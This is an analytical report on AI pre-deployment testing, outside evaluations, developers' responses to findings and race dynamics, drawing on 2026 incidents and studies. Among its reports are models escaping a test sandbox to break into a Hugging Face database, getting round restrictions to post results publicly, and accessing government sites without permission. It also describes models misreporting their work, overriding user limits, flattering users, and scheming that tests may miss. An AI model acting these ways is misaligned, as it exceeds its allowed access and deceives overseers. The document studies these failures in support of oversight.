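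Some harms can happen before a final checkpoint exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that tests just before release suit products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys. A powerful model can endanger other people while still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model, even if nobody was using it. An employee could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue goals its developer never intended, perhaps during training. METR still considers tests before release necessary, but asks developers to forecast dangerous abilities and test for them earlier, at the latest before widespread use inside the company.

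The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was harm of this kind. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test. The public had access to none of these models, so more testing of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have prevented the break-in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.

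Internal deployment can also reveal faults that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. It had instructions to post some results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed that this one would work around them.

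OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on the model's misbehaviour. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, using better monitoring. This caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. The replay was not an exact repeat, since a model may act differently the second time. The episode supports OpenAI's view that it should combine tests with limited, monitored use. But internal use is a safe way to look for faults only if staff can stop the model before it does serious damage, and the results were already public when OpenAI withdrew them.

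After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced alignment tests and restricted use for new Astra models. These measures are close to the minimum that METR had proposed eighteen months earlier.

### Testing the whole training run

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) goes further than METR and argues that outsiders should study how a model developed during training. It is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides this from the developer. A test of the final checkpoint would miss a scheming model only if the model were good at choosing when to misbehave and people could not understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might not yet meet both conditions, so the same tendency could be easier to see there.

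Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment. Evaluators could test checkpoints from different points in training. They could inspect the training data, perhaps starting with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Or they could review the developer's decisions, using a record of each warning sign and the developer's response.

The record of decisions matters because tests can miss a failed repair. A developer that keeps adjusting the training until a model passes may end up with a model that passes the tests but still has the faults. Suppose a repair that satisfies a test removes the fault 80% of the time and hides it 20% of the time. A developer that repairs ten faults independently then has an 89% chance of having hidden at least one (1 − 0.8^10). The final checkpoint would pass all ten tests either way, but an outsider with the record would know which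 repairs to recheck.

Such assessments could run alongside training, so Apollo does not expect them to delay releases. That would make them easier to keep under race pressure than tests that need a near-final version. Access is the harder problem, because training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data.

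Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea. It also admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and says nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice. But the case for looking at earlier checkpoints does not depend entirely on scheming, because tests during training exposed a more ordinary problem, the one Claude Opus 4 had with harmful instructions.

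### What sound practice would need

Before employees use a model widely, developers need to start testing it in an environment secure enough for a model that may misbehave. They also need to test again later, because early results apply to a version that may soon be out of date.

A developer that calls a tested checkpoint near-final should say how it measured the checkpoint's similarity to the released model. It could list every change since the test, then run the same prompts on both versions and compare how often specific faults occur. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, 3,000 runs of each version would detect a doubling of that rate roughly nine times in ten. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, the same comparison would take about 300,000 runs of each version. A developer could manage that for short conversations but not for tasks that take hours, where the claim of similarity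 will rest partly on judgement.

When the released model differs from the tested one, someone has to repeat the most important tests on the final version, with the safeguards that the public will get. These are the tests that led to a repair and those in which the model came close to a threshold in the developer's safety framework. The repeat should include new prompts, since the developer may have fitted a repair to the old ones. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data.

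Repeating the tests need not always involve another long period of outside access. Apollo has proposed that an evaluator send the developer a fixed set of tests, which the developer runs on its own checkpoints before returning the transcripts. A developer could do the same with the final version shortly before release. The evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the right version, and could not easily follow up on a surprising result. But for Claude Opus 4, even this limited check could have shown whether the behaviour behind Apollo's warning was still there.

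## Do developers act on what testing finds?

Mortgage banks sometimes learned that a loan had failed its review and bought it anyway. An AI developer could likewise have plenty of time, test the right version of a model, get a worrying result and still do nothing. The broadest evidence on how often this happens comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center that Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026. It looks at what AI companies and governments have publicly done about the findings of outside evaluators.

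### What happened to 179 serious findings

Casper and his co-authors identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, the most advanced models of their time, in 449 evaluation reports. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026. The co-authors classified 211 of the findings as adverse findings that rested on empirical results, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

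Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers checked whether the company had responded to each of these with a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. To count, the mitigation had to be proportionate to the finding, and the company had to document it publicly and say explicitly what had prompted it. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

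Governments did little more. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings and had taken binding action on only one.

The 86% figure counts every finding equally, and the reports contained about two and a half findings each on average. If a company ignored one report with ten related findings, that would count as ten missing responses. The figure also depends on what the researchers judged proportionate, so a small change by a company could count as a proportionate response or as a missing one.

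### Why a missing response does not prove inaction

The 14% of findings with a documented response equals the share that companies acted on multiplied by the share of those actions that they documented and credited, and neither share is known. Companies fixed about 28% of the problems if they credited half of their fixes, about 56% if they credited a quarter, and all of them if they credited one in seven.

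Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet about fixes. A detailed account of a fix can help an attacker work out what the weakness was. A developer may also repair a fault while training its next model, for several reasons at once, and never connect the repair to a particular report. In the case of GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals, SecureBio itself described how OpenAI supplied a repaired variant. If no one else had published this, the repair would not have met the study's definition.

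Recent tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, show how hard it can be to classify a company's reply. In spring 2026, its investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in less than 12 hours, and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes the companies' replies. Google said the tests involved earlier models and pointed to continuing improvements. Anthropic and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, said they had added protections since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and said the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives.

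The GAO published its report too late for the Belfer study, but most of these replies would probably not have counted anyway, because they describe general improvements rather than specific mitigations. The chatbots may well be safer now, though the GAO did not independently verify OpenAI's rerun.

A company may also reject a finding, sometimes with reason. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the agency's tests included too few trials for statistical significance. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk". Its testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen teenage accounts, and the parents' accounts had received only a handful of alerts. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened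 before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). If so, there may have been less to fix than Common Sense Media claimed.

Some findings may never reach the right people. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which reviews 12 schemes for reporting faults and incidents in AI systems, describes reporting as neither streamlined nor compatible across schemes. Other findings may be too recent for companies to have responded publicly, since anything published in August 2026 had been out for less than four months. Companies can also be slow to share information, even about serious incidents. In September OpenAI apologised for how it handled an incident in which its models accessed Australian government websites without permission. It had planned to give the agencies a detailed account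 after its investigation, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

But the study could also make companies look more responsive than they are, because it counts documented safeguards whether or not they work and misses findings that developers keep unpublished. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer, warns that some proposed reporting terms would let the developer stop publication. It cites a METR report on several companies as a better precedent, because METR did not need their approval to publish. But that report notes that some supporting context was removed without each omission being publicly marked.

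The 86% is therefore much better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of what companies do. The public can confirm an adequate response to only about one serious finding in seven. Companies probably acted on a larger share, perhaps a much larger one, but the study provides no way to estimate it.

It also doesn't cover the tests that developers run themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. Developers may act on internal findings more often, since their own staff choose the tests, trust the methods and report the results before release. But they can also suppress these findings more easily, as New Century's treatment of its own auditors suggests.

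### Decisions that changed in 2026

Several decisions by OpenAI in 2026 show a developer acting on what it had learned, though not always from a test.

| OpenAI's action | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused some frontier training | The break-in at Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, and longer for some large runs | Delayed work on Astra and its successors |
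| Slowed GPT-6 Astra in August | Its assessment of the model's hacking ability | 27 days from announcement to first release | Later release, with limits on the strongest cyber tools |
| Withdrew a model from internal use | Misbehaviour while staff were using it | Not stated | Slower internal work |
| Stopped most work with its most capable models in September | An agent's escape from its restrictions during training | Until new precautions were in place | Not stated |
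| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Planned internal tests | Permanent, with a successor 50 days later | A planned October launch |
| Repaired GPT-6.2 Astra before release | Planned internal and outside tests | Part of the testing period | No announced delay |

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a planned test stopping a release. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using external tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had planned to launch it within days or weeks, and it was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

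OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products and where it competes with Anthropic for the attention of software developers. It has not said how much the decision cost. It did not lose the whole generation of products, because customers could still buy a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses that model's prices for comparison.

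Outside pressure may have made it easier for OpenAI to hold off on the release. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, and President Trump was due to meet executives from the leading AI companies the next day. A misbehaving new model would have been unusually embarrassing that week. OpenAI's reason for waiting came from the tests, but it might have applied a lower safety standard in a quieter month.

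The two repairs to GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals also came from planned tests, one by OpenAI and one by SecureBio. Both fit into the time before release, so they are weaker evidence of what a company will give up, but they show that test results can lead to changes even late in the schedule.

The longest stoppages mostly followed accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used its two-week pause to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and raise its standards for alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's intentions. It kept some larger training runs paused for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. OpenAI said a significant number of other workloads remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

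In a second accident, on 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

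Anthropic also paused some work that summer, around the time it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. It is easier to judge how much its November pause set Anthropic back, because Amodei called the six-week training delay substantial.

A pause after an accident shows that a company can stop, but it is weak evidence of whether the company acts on tests, because the harm itself was the warning. Mortgage banks also stopped buying subprime loans once the losses became obvious. OpenAI's withdrawal of the internal model that had posted results on GitHub is an intermediate case, because the warning came from everyday use rather than a planned test. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, said the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though doing so somewhat set back its own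 progress. OpenAI later resumed limited internal use, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August after an assessment of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and suggests that the slowdown could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. But the break-in had happened only weeks earlier and had shown what a less capable model could do, so its influence on the decision would be hard to separate from that of the test results.

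OpenAI says it has since made such decisions routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to public release, and acknowledges that the company's requirements slow releases. It also says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves some doubt about who can insist on a delay.

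### AI counterparts of a waiver

An exact AI counterpart of a bank's waiver would be a case where a developer set a standard in advance, its model fell short, and the developer released the model without fixing it or adding an adequate safeguard.

Safety frameworks are often too vague to show whether developers act on test results. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the frameworks of twelve developers, concludes that vague commitments make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds and do not make clear who has authority to decide. Outsiders cannot say that a model failed a test if the framework does not define failure.

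Crossing a threshold in a framework is not in itself a failure. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, and that OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and kept its most powerful cyber tools for a limited group. That release is closer to Clayton's grade 2, for a loan that broke a rule but had a compensating strength. The comparison holds only if the safeguards work, and a developer judges its own safeguards, much as a lender argued for a better grade.

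GPT-5.5 is a similar case. In tests based on ordinary use, the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor, though it was much less likely to fabricate tool results. OpenAI thought grading errors might explain the bad results and planned to investigate, but released the model in the meantime. Zvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to check a test should assume the bad result is real. The faults were fairly minor, and OpenAI may have been right about the errors, but it decided in favour of release while still in doubt.

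The case of GPT-5.6 Sol is more serious. Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, reads the system card as showing that the model overrode users' restrictions too readily and had a problem with lying. Micah Carroll of OpenAI publicly pointed out its misbehaviour in coding tasks. OpenAI still released the model over several weeks, at first only to customers the White House had approved. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for much the same faults. Astra may have been worse, or riskier because it was more capable. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its alignment requirements since the Hugging Face break-in, so Astra may have had to meet a stricter standard.

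Even under its higher standard, OpenAI released a model with a known fault. It reported, in a passage quoted by Zvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had given a closely related problem, poor communication about its work, as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fault may have been milder, and the model did not have the same general decline in alignment. But OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model met the standard or received an exception.

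The best-known case of a developer releasing a model despite a warning from testers is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its formal tests looked good and users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The update flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and later said that launching it had been the wrong decision. The warning was an impression rather than a failed test, and OpenAI had no formal test for flattery then. Still, the company put customers' approval above its testers' doubts, which resembles the banks' choice to keep lenders happy more closely than any of the later cases does. The staff complaints about GPT-4o's original launch were about the time allowed for testing, not a specific result.

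A developer can also avoid waivers by loosening the rule. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control it. It rolled back this commitment in February 2026, partly because rivals might not pause. The Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Mortgage lenders also relaxed their own rules, after which loans that had needed a waiver could pass without one. A rule change at least applies openly to future models, unlike a waiver, which may leave no public trace.

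None of these cases fully matches a financial waiver. The GPT-4o update comes closest to overruling a reviewer, and GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest to accepting a product that was worse in a way the company had recently treated as disqualifying. The lack of a full match is weak evidence that true waivers are rare, because banks' waivers also stayed private until an official inquiry obtained Clayton's figures.

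### Developers and loan packagers compared

The banks waived 39% of the failed loans that Clayton reviewed, while 86% of the serious findings in the Belfer study had no adequate public response. These figures measure different things, so they do not show that developers do worse than the banks did. If researchers had looked for public, credited responses to Clayton's findings, the banks would have scored very badly, since those findings do not seem to have reached investors at all. Judging developers as the inquiry judged banks would require the developers' internal records of every failed test and of what they decided next.

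System cards give the public somewhat more information than mortgage prospectuses did. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, it disclosed their faults, whereas many banks misdescribed their waived loans to investors. Disclosure allows customers and critics to object and makes exceptions harder to hide, but it doesn't make a fault harmless, particularly to people who never chose to use the model.

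Acting on a test result can also achieve more in AI than it did with loans. Sending back the loans that failed did nothing about the unsampled ones, but when a developer fixes a model, every copy it releases has the fix. This advantage shrinks if the fix works only on the prompts that testers tried, because it then leaves other failures in place, much as sending back the sampled loans did.

OpenAI probably acted on its test results more reliably in the second half of 2026 than the loan packagers did on theirs. It abandoned a nearly finished model over faults it had found itself, at a real commercial cost. The public record of the mortgage boom contains few such decisions, apart from WaMu's suspension of Long Beach's securitizations. This judgement rests on a handful of cases at one company, which supplied most of the details itself and was under intense scrutiny at the time. There is too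 little evidence to say the same of Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, and only a little more for Anthropic. Even OpenAI may have only recently started acting this way, since earlier in 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite similar faults.

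## Is competition what makes developers test less?

Some outside testers have had only days with a new model, and OpenAI has released models with known faults. Race pressure could explain both, but even a company with no rivals would stop testing at some point, because delay costs it revenue and much of the harm from a missed fault may fall on other people. A simple example with one firm helps separate these incentives from race pressure.

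### When a firm stops testing

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and releasing it with the fault would cost the firm $300 million. If the firm tests for t weeks, it misses the fault with probability e^(−t/4), so each week removes about 22% of the remaining chance of missing it. Each week of delay costs the firm $2 million in lost sales. Its expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore 2t + 30 × e^(−t/4), since 10% of 300 is 30.

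The firm does best to keep testing until more testing costs as much as it saves. That happens when 7.5 × e^(−t/4) = 2, which gives t = 4 × ln(3.75), or 5.3 weeks. If a rival is about to release a similar product and delay costs 5 a week, the firm tests for only 1.6 weeks.

The fault might also cause 3,000 in harm to people outside the firm. If the firm had to pay for that too, it would test for 14.9 weeks when delay costs 2 and 11.2 weeks when delay costs 5.

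| The firm's situation | Weeks of testing | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs 2 a week | 5.3 | 27% |
| Delay costs 5 a week | 1.6 | 67% |
| Delay costs 2, and the firm counts harm to others | 14.9 | 2% |
| Delay costs 5, and the firm counts harm to others | 11.2 | 6% |
| Delay costs 2, and tests work twice as fast | 4.0 | 13% |

The higher cost of delay takes 3.7 weeks off the testing, whether or not the firm counts the harm to others. Ignoring that harm takes off 9.6 weeks. These numbers are invented, so the size of the gap means little, but a firm with no rivals could still test far less than the public would want. The 11.2 weeks may also be too short for the public, because part of the delay cost of 5 a week is business that goes to the rival, and those customers still get a product.

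In the last row, the firm's tests find faults twice as fast, so the chance of a miss is e^(−t/2). The firm tests for less time than in the first row but misses the fault half as often. If the cost of delay had instead risen from 2 to 2.75, the firm would also have tested for 4.0 weeks, but would have missed the fault 37% of the time. An outsider who knew only how long the firm tested could not tell these two cases apart.

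### Models of a race

The example takes the firm's loss from delay as given. In a race, that loss depends on what rivals do, and their choices depend on the firm's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this interaction among teams competing to create the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability affects who finishes first more than reducing safety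 does.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the rival would have been equally likely to cause a disaster. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

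More knowledge can make matters worse. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to limit its precautions so that the second team can't gain by cutting its own and overtaking. At e = 1, the leader's safety level therefore equals its lead, so a leader 0.1 ahead has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. With five teams, reducing enmity to e = 0.5 lowers the three figures to 20%, 44% and 45%.

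Extra rivals can make disaster less likely. When µ = 6, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

AI companies can try each other's products and compare benchmark scores, so they are probably closest to the model's public knowledge case. If so, Amodei's remark that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart is worrying, because narrow leads leave little room for precautions. But the model has a single race with a single prize. In the real market, a company that releases second can still sell its product and may release first next time, which makes losing less bad, much as a lower e would.

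*To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single choice of safety level with a race over many rounds. Developers who follow safety procedures spend more and advance more slowly than those who ignore them. Each violation raises a developer's chance of a setback, which in this model affects only the developer who took the risk.

The opposite assumption leads to a bleaker result. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI, and a catastrophe would harm both equally. If one player expects the other to deploy anyway, holding back would lose it the prize without sparing it from the catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. Tan concludes that greater danger does not slow the race and even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

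This conclusion assumes that holding back leaves the danger unchanged. If a company would lose 3,000 in a catastrophe, and its extra testing lowered the overall chance of one from 10% to 9%, the testing would be worth 30 to the company, and more if the catastrophe were larger. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide whether to race at all, whereas Tan's are already racing. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

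Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter the players. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in do not fit this prediction well, although pausing for a few weeks is much less drastic than leaving the race.

### A race between strangers online

These models show what rational players would do under certain assumptions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied what 338 people recruited online did. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

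The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their scores on a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

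The rules may partly explain the first result. In a game of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins with 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with about 12 for choosing Unsafe every time. The game strongly rewards a little corner-cutting at either level of risk, and both players have the same incentive to do it.

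The results that gave the paper its title come from later, exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were lower with each step of lead. But this association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were slightly higher with a larger lead.

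The experiment also cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to win. A direct test would have some people play alone, or make second place nearly as rewarding as first. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to the 3,000 of harm to others. The results do suggest that people respond when a rival cuts corners, but a player's earlier moves also influence the rival, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the link as causal.

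### What races do to scientists

Better causal evidence comes from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that takes longer risks losing it to a rival. Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. Researchers can therefore measure a structure's quality separately from its importance.

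Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting, from facts known before the project began, how often other scientists would cite the result. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

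Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein used a second group of scientists for comparison, whom the government funded to map a wide variety of proteins. These scientists had less reason to race, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in journals, against more than 80% for other scientists. If difficulty explained the poor quality, it should have affected both groups. But quality fell much more steeply as potential rose among the scientists competing for publication. From this difference, they estimate that competition made scientists finish high-potential structures over four months (about 20%) sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

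Another of their estimates is less convincing. Human proteins attract more races than those of other species because of their medical uses, so Hill and Stein used this difference to isolate the effect of competition. Taken literally, the result implies that a project certain to face a race would finish 5.2 years sooner, but the average project took only 1.75 years. Hill and Stein point out that the archive records only races that happened, which is a poor measure of how threatened scientists felt. Scientists might also have other reasons to hurry with human proteins.

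Hill and Stein tested this more directly with a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some at random that another team was probably working on something very similar and others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to take 11 months and the second 17. Yet the first group's index of planned checks was only 3.4% lower, though the gap was 5% to 10% for more substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Surveys in other sciences gave similar results. Only about a tenth of the structural biologists invited took part, and the project was imaginary, but the random assignment means the results can't be due to other differences between competitive projects and the rest.

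These findings make it more plausible that race pressure weakens testing at AI companies, since careful work in both fields takes time, and a rival can use that time to finish first. They also fit the finance studies, in which more competition was associated with looser checks on subprime loans. But the effect may be a different size at AI companies, because the four months include all the work on a structure, whereas a testing window covers only the checks. Finishing second may also do less harm to an AI company, which may still find plenty of customers, than to a scientist, who loses much of the credit.

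Protein research and AI also differ in how damage can be corrected. Later work on the same proteins closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but it usually required new experiments. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can fix a fault in its next model more cheaply than that, but it cannot undo a cyberattack that the first model made possible.

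### What developers say about their rivals

Some developers' safety rules take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

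The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, for much the same reason that the catastrophe drops out of Tan's model. Once a rival's product can help people attack computer systems, a second product with the same ability may add little danger, and every later developer could make the same argument. The requirement to stay more protective than rivals stops developers from lowering their safeguards all the way to the level of the least careful one, but that level still determines how far they can lower them.

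Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for political disinformation voluntary. The Decoder noted that the new framework came soon after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews. The timing suggests the two may be connected, but the clause concerns safeguards and doesn't mention testing time. It shows that OpenAI expected a rival's conduct to matter, but doesn't show that any rival had already caused it to test less. The framework was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

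Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is more direct evidence, because the company cited its rivals as part of the reason for dropping its commitment to pause training. But Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that November even though the old commitment was gone, so its written policy may be a poor guide to what the company does.

People worried about racing before either change. In its Charter, which Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to human-level general AI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead.

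Statements from people inside the companies in 2026 suggest the same thing. Amodei and the OpenAI employee roon both acknowledged that holding back had disadvantages. Their statements are good evidence that delay has disadvantages, but weaker evidence that these lead companies to shorten testing, because in both cases the company accepted the delay.

Executives' statements about competition may also be self-serving. A chief executive who stresses how much a delay hurts the company makes it look more responsible for accepting the delay, and blaming rivals can excuse a short test. Those who deny there is a problem have a product to defend. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI, for example, was answering testers' complaints when he defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness. His claim could be true even if competition had shortened the tests, as long as better methods made up for the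 lost time.

Many outside experts share the concern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophic harm within five years if developers and governments continued their existing practices.

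This adds little to the causal evidence. The experts rated a description in which racing already makes companies more likely to release unsafe systems, so they were judging how bad that would be more than whether it happens. The panel was also not fully independent of the race models. Many of the study's authors served as experts, and one of the authors, Han, co-wrote the race experiment.

### Other reasons for shorter tests

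Automation could shorten testing without weakening it, as in the last row of the first table. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a growing set of automated tests meant to keep up with more frequent releases, as well as slower examinations by experts. But automation explains shorter testing by a developer's own staff better than shorter testing by outsiders, who often have capped access and still need days for elicitation. It also doesn't fit well with the account of the Financial Times's sources, who said that OpenAI's testing had become less thorough as well as shorter.

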